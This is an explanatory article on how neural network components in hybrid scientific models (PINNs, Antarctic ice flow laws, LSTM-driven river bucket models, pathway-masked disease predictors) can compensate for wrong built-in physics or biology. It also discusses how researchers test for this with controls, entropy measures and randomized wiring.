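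| Data | Reaction in the model | Error in reaction | Error in u | Error in u, solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | correct form | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.84% |
| Exact | λcos(u) | 42% | 3.2% | 11% |
| Exact | 0.2cos(u) + network | 2.7% | 0.34% | 0.66% |
| Noisy | correct form | 0.63% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Noisy | λcos(u) | 36% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Noisy | 0.2cos(u) + network | 7.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

With exact data and the wrong form, the reaction was 42% off but u was only 3.2% off, because the measurements kept u close to its true value. Solving the equation again without the measurements to constrain it more than tripled the error in u. An engineer can check a real system the same way, by comparing the new solution with the measurements.

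The second network corrected most of the error, but an accurate prediction of u did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the missing term. Zhou and colleagues also tried the correction with a Bayesian PINN, which learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. On the noisy data, it predicted u more accurately than their own method (1.1% error against 1.6%) but estimated the missing reaction term less accurately (11% against 7.2%).

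They repeated the test on a substance that spreads while it reacts, replacing the true reaction term, 2u(1 − u), with a multiple of u². The second network again improved the predictions substantially, but they were still less accurate than with the correct equation. In their other tests, the model assumed the ordinary law of viscosity for fluids that do not obey it.

### What else the second network can learn

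A second network that can represent a function of any shape can compensate for whatever the first network predicts, so only the measurements restrict that prediction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that different corrections may fit sparse or noisy data about equally well.

In the paper's example, the data included measurements of both u and f, so the correction s had a single answer, du/dt − f − 0.2cos(u). If the instrument had recorded f as 0.1 too high throughout, the network would have learned a correction 0.1 too low and fitted the data just as well. An engineer might then have reported the instrument's error as a steady loss in the system.

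Noise can do more damage, because the correction depends on the slope of u. The noise in the measurements of u had a standard deviation of 0.01. A ripple with that amplitude, repeating ten times during the recording, has slopes of up to 0.63, while the true reaction never exceeds 0.375. If the first network fitted the ripple, the second would learn a false term larger than the true reaction.

*A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) recommends giving the model enough prior information about the scale on which the discrepancy varies in space and perhaps in time. Requiring s to change slowly would rule out the ripple, but it would also hide a real missing term that acts only in a narrow region, such as the steep front in Burgers' equation.

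Another response is to report how uncertain the correction is. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the stated uncertainty was wider with a correction than with the correct equation, and it covered the errors. Ma and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. Neither approach would expose the faulty instrument, because every estimate would share its error.

Repeating the experiment under different conditions is a better test. A real missing term should depend on the state of the system in the same way each time, while noise should not. The method of Ma and colleagues suits this test because it learns from many versions of a problem at once, and its correction takes the predicted solution as an input. The method substantially reduced errors in four problems, including cavity flow and the stretching of a rubber-like solid. Podina, Eastman and Kohandel, in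 *Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, also look for a formula that matches the learned term, since a formula such as u(1 − u) is easier to test on a new experiment than a network is.

### The flow law of Antarctic ice

Ice shelves are floating platforms of ice that extend over the sea from glaciers on land and slow the glaciers behind them. To predict how the ice moves, models need a flow law, an equation relating stress to the rate at which ice deforms. The standard one is Glen's flow law, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Flow laws for ice constrained by 70 years of laboratory experiments*, write as

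strain rate = A σⁿ exp(−Q/RT)

Here σ is the stress, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and Q an energy that sets how strongly temperature affects the deformation rate. The factor A covers everything else, including impurities. Modellers usually set n to 3, so doubling the stress makes ice deform eight times as fast.

Millstein, Minchew and Pegler (2022), in *Ice viscosity is more sensitive to stress than commonly assumed*, called Glen's law largely untested. From satellite observations of ice shelves, they estimated the stress exponent n at about 4.1 in fast-flowing areas, which would mean that doubling the stress makes ice deform about seventeen times as fast. Riel and Minchew, in *High-dimensional flow law parameter calibration and uncertainty quantification over Antarctic ice shelves*, also estimated A and n from observations. Both studies kept the form of Glen's law and sought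 better values for its parameters.

Wang, Lai and colleagues tested the form of the flow law itself in *Deep learning the flow law of Antarctic ice shelves* (*Science*, 2025). They used satellite and airborne radar data, collected between 2007 and 2018, on the speed and thickness of five ice shelves, according to Stanford University's *AI reveals insights into the flow of Antarctic ice* (2025).

One method left out Glen's law instead of adding a correction to it, and used a network to set the viscosity, the ice's resistance to flow, at every point. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning On Polar Ice* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier version of the method as making no assumption about how viscosity depends on strain rate. The network also needed no measurements of viscosity.

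The researchers kept the balance of forces fixed, using the shallow-shelf equations, in which gravity makes the ice spread and its viscosity resists. In these equations, the ice moves at the same speed at every depth, which is a reasonable approximation for floating ice because the water beneath exerts little drag. *DIFFICE-jax* (Wang and Lai, 2025) describes the software, which penalises violations of these equations and computes viscosity as the exponential of a network's output so that it is always positive.

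After training, researchers can calculate the strain rate from the predicted velocities and compare it with the inferred viscosity. Under Glen's law with n = 3, the viscosity of ice at a given temperature is proportional to the strain rate raised to the power −2/3, which plots as a straight line with slope −2/3 on logarithmic axes. Other values of n give straight lines with other slopes, so a curve or a scatter of points suggests that something besides n is wrong.

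The result differed between two parts of the shelves. Near the land, where the ice is under compression, the ice behaved much as it does in laboratory experiments. An earlier abstract, *Accessing ice effective viscosity using physics-informed deep learning* (2023), gave values of n between 1 and 3 there. The *Science* paper found that flow in this zone follows a composite law, which adds together several ways ice can deform and depends on the size of the ice crystals.

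This zone covers less than 5% of the shelves. The same law did not hold in the rest, where the ice stretches out to sea. The researchers found that the ice there is anisotropic, meaning its resistance depends on the direction of the force, much as wood splits more easily along the grain. Most earlier models had assumed the same resistance in all directions. Glen's law has no term for direction, so no choice of A and n can correct that assumption.

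### How strong the evidence is

The trained network matched the observed speeds and thicknesses to within about 1–3%, and its residuals were small. *DIFFICE-jax* treats the small residuals as a sign that the inferred viscosity is accurate. They show that the viscosity agrees with the equations, but the equations could still be missing an important force. For example, friction would slow a shelf that scraped over an uncharted rise in the seabed. The shallow-shelf equations don't include friction from below, so the network could account for the slower flow only by overestimating the ice's viscosity.

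Temperature and damage affect the estimate too. With the values Fan and colleagues list for Glen's law, ice at −20 °C deforms about a third as fast as ice at −10 °C under the same stress. Cracks weaken a shelf as a whole, even if the ice between them has not changed. A map of inferred viscosity shows only the combined result of all these effects.

The anisotropic model also has more than one viscosity to adjust, so it would be likely to fit better even if the ice were the same in all directions. With a single viscosity, the same value has to satisfy two force-balance equations at each point, one for each horizontal direction. Noise adds to the risk of a misleading fit. Wang and Lai warn that PINNs trained on observations often "cheat" by overfitting, and their software samples more points where the errors are large to try to prevent this.

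Evidence beyond the fit supports the finding. The viscosity maps captured the suture zones, bands where ice from neighbouring glaciers has joined, although the network's inputs did not identify them. There is also a known physical process that could produce anisotropy, in which ice crystals line up as the ice deforms. Rathmann, Richards and colleagues report that this alignment may soften or harden ice by several orders of magnitude. According to the Stanford account, the researchers do not yet know what causes the anisotropy in the stretching zone.

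In a separate test of Glen's law, Fan and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the *Science* paper, compared flow laws with measurements from 70 years of laboratory experiments. For ice that had deformed by only 1–2%, the stress differed from the prediction of Glen's law by more than a factor of two in 19% of cases. A law with three components reduced that to less than 1%. For ice that had deformed by 8% or more, Glen's law was off by more than a factor of two in 79% of cases, compared with about 1% for a single power law with n = 3.5.

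These results support a composite law for ice that has deformed little. But a simple power law with better parameter values fitted the more deformed ice reasonably well, which complicates the case against using one. Fan and colleagues consider the power law better suited to the large-scale flow of ice sheets. Because the experiments compress or shear small samples, they cannot show how a whole ice shelf responds to being pulled in different directions.

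### Consequences for sea-level forecasts

If warmer seas thin an ice shelf, the shelf holds back the glaciers behind it less firmly and the stress on them rises. The flow law determines how much faster the ice then deforms. According to the *Science* paper, the value of n near the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, determines how much ice crosses that line and whether the line is stable. The viscosity maps also help predict where rifts will form.

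A wrong flow law can affect another part of the forecast. Modellers usually cannot observe how fast a glacier slides over its bed. Instead, they use the flow law to calculate the speed due to deformation, subtract that from the observed surface speed and attribute the rest to sliding, as Fan and colleagues explain. The sliding estimate therefore offsets any error in the flow law, so the model matches today's speed even if the law is wrong.

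The error could return later, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a glacier moves at 500 metres a year, with 200 from deformation with n = 4 and 300 from sliding. A model with the wrong flow law, n = 3, gives only 100 metres of deformation, so its modellers attribute 400 to sliding and the total is still 500. If the stress then rises by 20% and sliding increases in proportion to it, the glacier speeds up to about 775 metres a year, but the model predicts about 653.

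## River models given an absurd catchment

In the glacier example, an overestimate of sliding hid an error in the flow law. Hydrologists have tested how far this kind of compensation can go. They built a river model with a deliberately absurd structure, attached a neural network to it and measured how well the combination predicted the flow of real rivers.

### A network that resets the model every day

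Hydrologists often represent a catchment, the area of land that drains into a river, as a few connected stores of water, which they call buckets. Rain and melting snow fill the buckets, evaporation and outflow empty them, and the outflows together make up the river's flow. In the simplest kind of bucket, the daily outflow q is proportional to the stored water s:

q = s/k

The water a bucket holds and the water it releases are both measured as depths spread over the whole catchment. The daily release is the amount held divided by k, so a bucket holding 100 mm releases 5 mm a day if k is 20 and 2 mm a day if k is 50. Hydrologists normally fit k to past records of the river and then leave it fixed.

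A long short-term memory (LSTM) network can predict the flow without any buckets. It is a recurrent network, meaning it reads its input in sequence, here one day of weather at a time, and carries a set of numbers from each day to the next. These *hidden states* act as its memory, so snow that fell in January can affect the flow it predicts for March.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, combined an LSTM with a bucket model. The LSTM reads the weather and some fixed characteristics of the catchment, such as its soil, and outputs a new set of parameters for the bucket model for each day. The bucket model then calculates the flow. The LSTM trains only on the error in the flow, without correct parameter values to learn from.

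The researchers did limit the range of each parameter. They took a minimum and a maximum from earlier studies and converted the LSTM's raw output o with the formula

parameter = minimum + sigmoid(o) × (maximum − minimum)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Without these limits, the LSTM could not find parameters that made a working model. The built-in structure of this hybrid therefore consists of the arrangement of the buckets, the rule that water is neither created nor destroyed, and the permitted ranges.

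Hydrologists usually grade such models with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − predicted flow)² / Σ(observed flow − average observed flow)²

A perfect prediction scores 1. A model that predicts the river's average flow every day scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0, with no lower limit.

### Three structures

The researchers used records from 669 British catchments, training on 1980 to 1997 and testing on 1998 to 2008. They compared three bucket models, each with and without the LSTM.

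The standard structure has five stores. One holds snow and another holds soil water. The other three feed the river at different speeds: a fast-flow store for heavy rain, an "interflow" store for water moving through the ground at moderate depth, and a slow "baseflow" store for deep groundwater. Eight parameters control the flows between them.

The one-bucket structure replaces all this with a single store and two parameters, k and a factor that scales evaporation. It represents almost nothing about how a catchment works, except that water is conserved and takes time to leave.

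The researchers made the third structure, "NonSense", wrong on purpose to serve as a control, as biologists have done with random gene pathways. It has no fast-flow store, and the remaining stores are in the wrong order. Rain enters the deep groundwater first, rises to the interflow store and then to the soil, and only from there enters the river.

These are the median scores:

| Structure | Alone | With the LSTM |
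|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsensical | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None | – | 0.87 |

The LSTM raised the nonsensical model's score from 0.51 to 0.80, higher than the standard model scored on its own. The nonsensical hybrid beat the standalone standard model in 60% of the catchments. It might have done better if its recession constants had been allowed wider ranges, because training pushed those of its first two stores to their lower limits, which moves water through them as quickly as possible.

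The one-bucket hybrid did slightly better than the standard hybrid. Hydrologists often treat alternative structures as competing hypotheses about a catchment and compare how well they predict its flow. Comparing these hybrids would have favoured the hypothesis with almost no hydrology in it. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against choosing between structures this way.

The formula q = s/k helps explain why the structure matters so little. If the single bucket holds 100 mm and the river should carry 8 mm today, a k of 12.5 produces the right flow. If no rain falls and the river should carry 3 mm tomorrow, a k of about 31 produces that from the remaining 92 mm. The researchers allowed k to vary from 1 to 500, so a bucket holding 100 mm can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm a day. Because k can change every day, the bucket limits how much water can leave in the long run but has little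 influence on when it leaves.

Many British rivers have reservoirs and withdrawals that the standard model does not represent, which may have made the original comparison unfair. The researchers therefore repeated it on 60 catchments with little human influence. The standard model alone still scored 0.76 there, and the nonsensical hybrid scored 0.82.

### The soil moisture check

None of the hybrids predicted flow better than the LSTM alone. The usual argument for building them anyway is that their stores have a physical meaning. The soil store, for example, should show how wet the soil is, even though the training data contain no soil moisture measurements.

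Acuña Espinoza and colleagues checked this against ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions that combines a physical model with weather observations. The median correlation between the standard hybrid's soil store and ERA5-Land was 0.86, the same as for the standard model alone. Taken by itself, this looks like good evidence that the hybrid had kept its physical meaning.

But the nonsensical hybrid scored 0.85, and the single bucket scored 0.82. The researchers attribute this to the weather, because rain wets soil, evaporation dries it, and every model received the same data on both. Almost any store that fills and empties with the weather will correlate well with soil moisture, wherever it sits in the model. The check could have revealed a badly broken store, but not whether the modelled catchment made sense.

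The daily parameters were more informative. If the bucket model described the catchment perfectly, the best parameters would be constant. In one catchment, the standard hybrid's parameters rose and fell with the seasons, plausibly because water moves less easily through dry soil. In another, most of them jumped from day to day. The LSTM also helped a lot in that catchment, raising the score from 0.73 to 0.90. The researchers concluded that the rapid changes were making up for something missing from the bucket model.

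### A test with a known answer

In February 2026, some of the same researchers turned this observation into a measurement. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, began with an artificial river whose true structure they knew. It had one store, with outflow

Q = S^β / k

where S is the stored water, β is 1.2 and k is 24. A third parameter, α, multiplied evaporation by 0.8. They fed real weather from five British catchments into this model and treated the resulting flow as the observations. Then they trained an LSTM alone and several hybrids to reproduce it.

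The first hybrid had the true structure. Its LSTM was free to change the parameters every day but kept them almost constant at their true values, 0.8, 1.2 and 24. Another hybrid had the true structure plus an unnecessary parameter, a storage threshold below which no water flows out. Training reduced this threshold to zero, which removes it from the model, and the other three parameters again took their true values.

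Two hybrids had wrong structures. One used a store with Q = S/k and an overflow level, and the other used two such stores in a row. Both still reproduced the flow almost perfectly, so the error was visible in their parameters rather than their scores. k rose when the river was low and fell when it was high, because the LSTM was changing it to make up for the missing exponent. Leaving the overflow aside, S/k equals S^1.2/24 only if k is 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and about 9.5 when it holds 100 mm.

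To compare hybrids, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues needed a single number for how much the LSTM was doing. They chose *entropy*, which measures how widely a quantity spreads over its possible values. For a quantity x with probability density p(x), it is

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0. If it stays within a hundredth of that range, its entropy is log 0.01, or about −4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The less a parameter changes, the lower its entropy, down to minus infinity for a constant.

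Measuring the entropy of the parameters gave a misleading ranking. The hybrid with the unnecessary parameter scored lower than the one with the true structure, because each additional parameter that barely changes lowers the total. The researchers measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead. Every LSTM tested had ten hidden states, all limited to values between −1 and 1, so the totals were comparable.

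This also made it possible to include the LSTM without buckets. An LSTM attached to a structure should need less activity than an LSTM working alone if the structure helps with the prediction, and more if it is an obstacle. The results for the artificial river fitted this expectation. Entropy was lowest with the true structure, then rose in order through the true structure with the unnecessary parameter, the LSTM alone, the single store with the wrong formula, and the two stores with the wrong formula.

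The artificial data contained no noise, however, and all the models fitted them about equally well. Real rivers offer neither advantage.

### Cancelled constraints in real catchments

The researchers then applied the measure to hybrids trained on 671 British catchments, with 64 hidden states and the same three structures as in 2024. The median entropy was −151.2 nats for the LSTM alone, −128.2 for the nonsensical hybrid, −113.1 for the standard hybrid and −111.0 for the one-bucket hybrid. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, so by this measure the buckets usually made the problem harder. The standard hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments.

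Low entropy does not by itself mean that a structure is realistic, because the nonsensical structure had the lowest entropy of the three. To find out why it did so well, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked inside the hybrids, using a catchment where the nonsensical one had the lowest entropy of all the models, including the LSTM alone.

Without an LSTM, the nonsensical model's three stores delay and smooth the rain too much, because all the water has to pass through each of them in turn. In the hybrid, the LSTM changed the parameters so that some of the stores stopped having this effect. The clearest case is the soil store, whose outflow is

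outflow = inflow × (s/s_max)^β

Here s is the water in the soil and s_max is the most the soil can hold. The standalone model had a fixed s_max of 398.6 mm. With 80 mm in the soil and β set to 2 (figures invented for illustration), it would pass on only 4% of any new water. In the hybrid, s_max averaged 83.5 mm and closely followed s. When s equals s_max, all the new water goes straight through. The hybrid still used the soil equation, but the equation no longer held water back.

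The LSTM also kept the level of the groundwater store nearly constant much of the time. The researchers concluded that the hybrid worked essentially as a single store with a delay. The nonsensical structure had low entropy because the LSTM could easily turn it into a simpler one that suited the river.

In this catchment, the LSTM also bypassed part of the sensible structure. It left the standard model's baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. The standard model had predicted the river's flow fairly well without an LSTM, and the hybrid's predictions were similar, so a hydrologist comparing the two would have had no reason to suspect that the hybrid wasn't using the baseflow store.

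Entropy is therefore useful mainly as a sign that a model needs a closer look. High entropy suggests that the LSTM is compensating for something, while low entropy can mean either that the structure is right or that the LSTM is cancelling it in a simple way. Only the daily parameters and water levels can show which. In the 671-catchment comparison, the models also differed in accuracy, so differences in entropy are harder to interpret than in the artificial test.

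Restricting the LSTM reduced its ability to compensate. When the researchers let it change only β in the standard model and fixed the other seven parameters, the hybrid scored only slightly better than the standalone model, and its entropy was higher than with all eight parameters free. The LSTM was adjusting β to compensate for the whole model, with little success. This agrees with the toy problem, where limiting the correction to a constant restored the meaning of the slope. However, the restriction also reduces the gain in accuracy that the network was added to provide.

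Some hydrologists connect the two parts differently, by running a fixed bucket model first and giving its results to an LSTM as extra inputs. The LSTM can ignore these inputs, so the bucket model doesn't constrain it. Even here, the output of the nonsensical model lowered the LSTM's entropy in nearly 80% of the catchments. The researchers do not know why, but the result suggests that an input can be useful for prediction without being physically meaningful.

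In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, a conference summary of this work, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) warn that a network tends to overwrite its constraints "silently". They call it "risky at best" to claim that a model is interpretable because of the constraints its designers prescribed.

### A true law and records that do not balance

High entropy can mean that the structure is wrong, but the LSTM may also be compensating for errors in the rainfall data. The distinction matters for conservation of water, the one part of the bucket models that is certainly true.

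In the 2024 experiment, the standard hybrid scored below zero in 44 of the 669 catchments, which is worse than predicting the average flow every day. The LSTM alone scored below zero in only three. Of the 44 catchments, 37 were also among the worst for the standard model without an LSTM. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues took this as a sign of faulty input data, which an LSTM alone can correct for because it does not have to conserve water.

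An invented example shows how a true law can produce such a bad score. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 500 mm evaporates and 500 mm runs into the river, but the rainfall record wrongly gives 1,300 mm. An LSTM alone can learn that a recorded millimetre of rain produces less flow than usual in this catchment. A model that conserves water cannot discard the extra 300 mm. If evaporation cannot exceed 500 mm and the stores cannot keep filling, the extra water must go into the river, so the model predicts 800 mm of flow a year instead of 500.

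That is an excess of 0.82 mm a day. If the river's daily flow has a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, the excess alone brings the NSE down to 1 − (0.82/0.7)², or about −0.4, even if the model times every rise and fall perfectly. The opposite error can occur when groundwater from a neighbouring catchment feeds the river, so that more water flows out than the rainfall record can account for.

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this problem might explain why LSTMs predict rivers better than traditional models do. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested the idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using a network that must conserve water but has no other hydrology built in.

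That network is the mass-conserving LSTM, or MC-LSTM, which Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, had introduced two years earlier. In an ordinary LSTM, the memory cells hold abstract numbers. In an MC-LSTM, they hold amounts of water, and each day's calculation has three steps:

1. The network divides the day's rain among the cells, in fractions that add up to 1.
2. It moves water between cells, again in fractions that add up to 1 for each cell.
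3. It releases a fraction of the water in each cell and keeps the rest.

The total amount of water is conserved whatever fractions the network learns. Suppose two cells hold 10 and 20 mm, 6 mm of rain falls, and the network splits the rain equally and moves nothing between the cells. They now hold 13 and 23 mm. If the network releases a tenth of the first and half of the second, 12.8 mm leaves and 23.2 mm stays, which adds up to the 36 mm of stored water and rain.

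Not all rain reaches the river, so Frame and colleagues' version uses some cells to collect water that evaporates, sinks into deep aquifers or is removed for human use. This weakens the constraint, because the network can remove surplus water by sending it to those cells, though it still can't add water beyond what falls as rain.

Hoedt and colleagues tested the MC-LSTM on 447 American catchments. Its median NSE was 0.744, slightly below an ordinary LSTM's 0.763. It did slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM.

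Frame and colleagues used 530 American catchments and two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, which disagree about how much rain falls in the long run, especially in the east. At least one must be wrong, so a model that conserves water ought to suffer with it. They compared both kinds of LSTM with the Sacramento model, a traditional bucket model fitted to each catchment separately:

| Model | Median NSE, Daymet | Median NSE, NLDAS |
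|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento model | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With Daymet data, the Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. The MC-LSTM avoided this problem because it could learn where Daymet's rainfall was too high and send the excess water to cells that do not feed the river.

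Conserving water therefore lowered the network's score by about 0.01 with one dataset and by no measurable amount with the other, while the Sacramento model scored 0.07 to 0.12 below the ordinary LSTM. Frame and colleagues concluded that enforcing conservation appears to harm predictions but explains only a small part of that gap. The harm was also inconsistent. On the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another common score, the ordinary LSTM did better in more catchments with Daymet, but the MC-LSTM did better in more with NLDAS.

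Two differences help reconcile this with the results from the 44 British catchments. A median is not very sensitive to the worst cases, and 44 catchments are under 7% of the total. The standard British model also had fewer ways to remove surplus water, because none of its eight parameters scales evaporation directly. The one-bucket hybrid had such a parameter, which the LSTM could use to raise evaporation by up to half. This may partly explain the hybrid's slightly higher median score, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

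### Floods and droughts outside the records

So far the comparison favours the LSTM without buckets. But those tests used weather broadly similar to that in the training data, and engineers often add physical laws to help a model handle conditions it wasn't trained on.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this on 531 American catchments. They trained only on years when the river stayed below its five-year flood, the level it exceeds about once in five years, and tested on years when it went higher. Their hybrid ran 16 copies of HBV, a standard bucket model, in parallel. An LSTM set all the parameters but could change only two in each copy from day to day.

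Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM alone, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. On the most extreme floods, the hybrid had slightly lower errors than the LSTM and could predict higher peaks. The advantage is weak evidence for the hybrid because it was smaller than the variation from retraining the same model with different random starting weights.

The higher peaks, however, have a plausible mechanism. An ordinary LSTM calculates the flow as a weighted sum of its hidden states, which cannot go above 1 or below −1, so once training has fixed the weights, its predictions have an upper limit no matter how much rain falls. A bucket has no such limit, because its outflow grows with the water in it.

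*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 37 tests released in November 2026, examines this kind of behaviour directly. Li, Li and colleagues first showed why the usual score, NSE, is not enough by fitting two bucket models to the same artificial river. The model that conserved water scored 0.97, and the one that lost 15% of its water without reporting it still scored 0.93.

Each of the 37 tests runs a model on invented weather and checks whether the response is physically possible. Many run the model twice, changing only one thing about the weather, such as making a storm larger or the air warmer. The researchers applied the tests to an LSTM for flood forecasting whose trained weights are public. The LSTM outputs only river flow, so they could not score 26 of the tests, most of which need quantities such as evaporation or stored water. The LSTM failed six of the other eleven.

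The LSTM failed a test in which the researchers made the largest storm in the record up to ten times bigger, adding 526 mm of rain. It predicted that only 35 mm of the added rain, or 7%, would reach the river, although the imaginary catchment's soil could hold no more than 320 mm. An exact bucket model sent between 56% and 100% of the added rain to the river. In a test with no rain for two years, the LSTM predicted a steady flow of about 0.3 mm a day. In another, adding a 120 mm storm slightly lowered the predicted flow on some later days.

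The model passed five tests, including one for whether a storm affects the river before the rain falls and one for whether a wet catchment produces more runoff than a dry one.

These failures call for some caution because the catchment does not exist, and the researchers had to supply average values for characteristics that the LSTM takes as input. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always distinguish a violation of physics from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The distinction may matter little to someone forecasting a record flood, since those inputs will also be unfamiliar.

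Models with physics built in did not do much better overall. Traditional models passed 76% of the tests that could be scored, and models based on machine learning, including those with built-in physics, passed 74%. A hybrid of HBV and a neural network passed the tests for extreme rain and warming, which the LSTM had failed, but it failed six others. In one of those, the researchers changed snowfall to rain without changing the amount of water, and the hybrid's runoff fell by 34.8% of that amount. The permitted difference was 5%.

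The set also included a network that conserves water by design, in five versions saved at different stages of training. All five accounted for their water to within 0.001% of the rainfall, but each failed two to six other tests. In one version saved late in training, a 60 mm storm produced 2.3 mm less runoff from a wet catchment than from a dry one.

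## Disease predictors wired by gene pathways

Biologists also use controls like the hydrologists' nonsensical catchment. The structure they build into a model is often a set of gene pathways, which are groups of genes whose products work together on one task in the cell, such as repairing DNA or passing on a hormone's signal. Databases such as Reactome and KEGG list the genes in each pathway. Reactome also records which narrow pathways belong to broader ones.

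Biologists build these records into neural networks that predict disease, partly because they have data on few patients. P-NET, a network from 2021 that predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread, has 27,687 input features but only about 1,000 patients to learn from. Such a network could easily fit chance patterns if it had every possible connection. Researchers also hope that naming nodes after pathways will make the predictions easier to explain.

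### A network with most of its connections missing

In an ordinary network, every node in one layer connects to every node in the next, but in a pathway network, a gene connects only to the pathways that list it. Programmers enforce this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the grid of weights. The network multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so a zero removes a connection and training cannot restore it. *TRAPS* (2026) describes BINN, a network that continues up Reactome's hierarchy in the same way, from 1,706 pathways to 656, then 306, then 163 broad ones.

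The mask is a hard constraint. The review *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2024) warns that this limits the network's ability to explore connections biologists don't yet know about.

A toy network with four genes and two pathways shows the idea. Each pathway node adds up its genes, with a learned weight for each, and the predicted risk is a weighted sum of the two nodes. (Real networks also apply a nonlinear function at each node.)

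| Wiring | Genes connected to pathway P | Genes connected to pathway Q |
|---|---|---|
| From the database | A, B | B, C, D |
| Randomized | A, D | A, B, C |

Both versions have five of the eight possible connections, two into P and three into Q. Only one of the 24 ways to wire the network with those counts matches the database. Real pathway networks are much sparser. In P-NET, the database permits about 0.2% of the possible connections between genes and pathways.

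### Shuffling the pathways

Removing the mask is a simple way to test whether the pathways help. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a 2025 review by Selby and colleagues, describes a network that predicted drug response less well without its mask. But removing a mask also gives the network many more weights to learn, so the test can't show whether the benefit came from the biology or from having fewer connections.

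Randomized wiring can separate them. Biologists were already using a related control in 2010, according to *Post-transcriptional knowledge in pathway analysis increases the accuracy of phenotypes classification*. They made decoys by replacing a pathway's genes with random ones while keeping its structure, then checked whether their software favored the real pathways over the decoys.

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) applied randomization to published pathway networks. They suspected that the benefit came from sparsity, meaning the small number of connections, and had little to do with biology. They reviewed 20 networks published between 2018 and 2024. Two had no available code and three lacked usable data, which left 15 to run.

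For each network, the researchers shuffled the connections while keeping the total number of connections and the number of genes in each pathway. For models that represent pathways as graphs or images, they randomized the graph's links or the genes in the image. They then randomly split the patients 20 times, each time using 80% for training and 20% for testing. The randomized networks used the settings, such as the learning rate, that had worked best for the real pathways, so any advantage from the settings should have gone to the real ones.

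These are the average scores for six of the networks:

| Network | Prediction | Score | Real pathways | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPVNN | cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| P-NET | spread of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
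| PathGNN | long-term survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. The C-index is a similar measure for survival times, and R² is the share of variation the model accounts for. P-NET has a range because the researchers shuffled the links between genes and pathways, the links between pathways, and then both.

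None of the 15 networks did significantly better with real pathways. Three of them, MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN, did significantly better with random ones.

Those three wins probably mean little. The margins were between 0.005 and 0.013, and most of DeepKEGG's margin came from bladder cancer, one of six cancers in its data. The 20 test groups also overlapped because they came from the same patients, so the significance tests may have overstated the evidence. The ties matter more, though they do not prove that the pathways have no effect. PASNet's AUC, for example, was about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.067 across test groups, and that much variation could hide a small benefit.

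A single shuffle might have produced unusually good wiring by luck, so Caranzano and colleagues made 30 more random versions of five networks and ran each version 20 times. The original random versions were typical. They also removed the most predictive features in stages, in case a few strong genes were masking the pathways' contribution, and still found no significant difference.

They then tested whether the database at least gives the right number of connections. For the same five networks, they tried random wiring with 60% to 99% of the connections missing. The database's sparsity was never significantly better than the best random level, and it was significantly worse for BINN and DeepKEGG.

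### Why the wiring might not matter

A pathway network's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its wiring is right. But the pathways could be correct and still make no difference to the prediction.

Suppose that in the toy network each mutated gene adds the same amount to a patient's risk. With the database's wiring, P can add up the effects of A and B, and Q those of C and D. With the random wiring, P can add up the effects of A and D, and Q those of B and C. Both networks can predict the risk perfectly, because the total is the same however the genes are grouped.

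Some evidence suggests that P-NET relies on effects of this kind. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained it on artificial data in which they controlled the effects of single genes and the correlations between genes. P-NET used the single-gene effects more readily. Strengthening the correlations rarely improved its predictions with 1,000 samples but usually did with 10,000. The real P-NET data set has close to 1,000 samples.

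Incomplete records are another possible reason. PINNet has 8,922 genes but only 7,095 connections between genes and pathways, so at least 1,827 of its genes aren't in any listed pathway. Its designers added a separate, fully connected branch so that those genes can contribute. Caranzano and colleagues also point out that the databases are static, while real pathways change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease.

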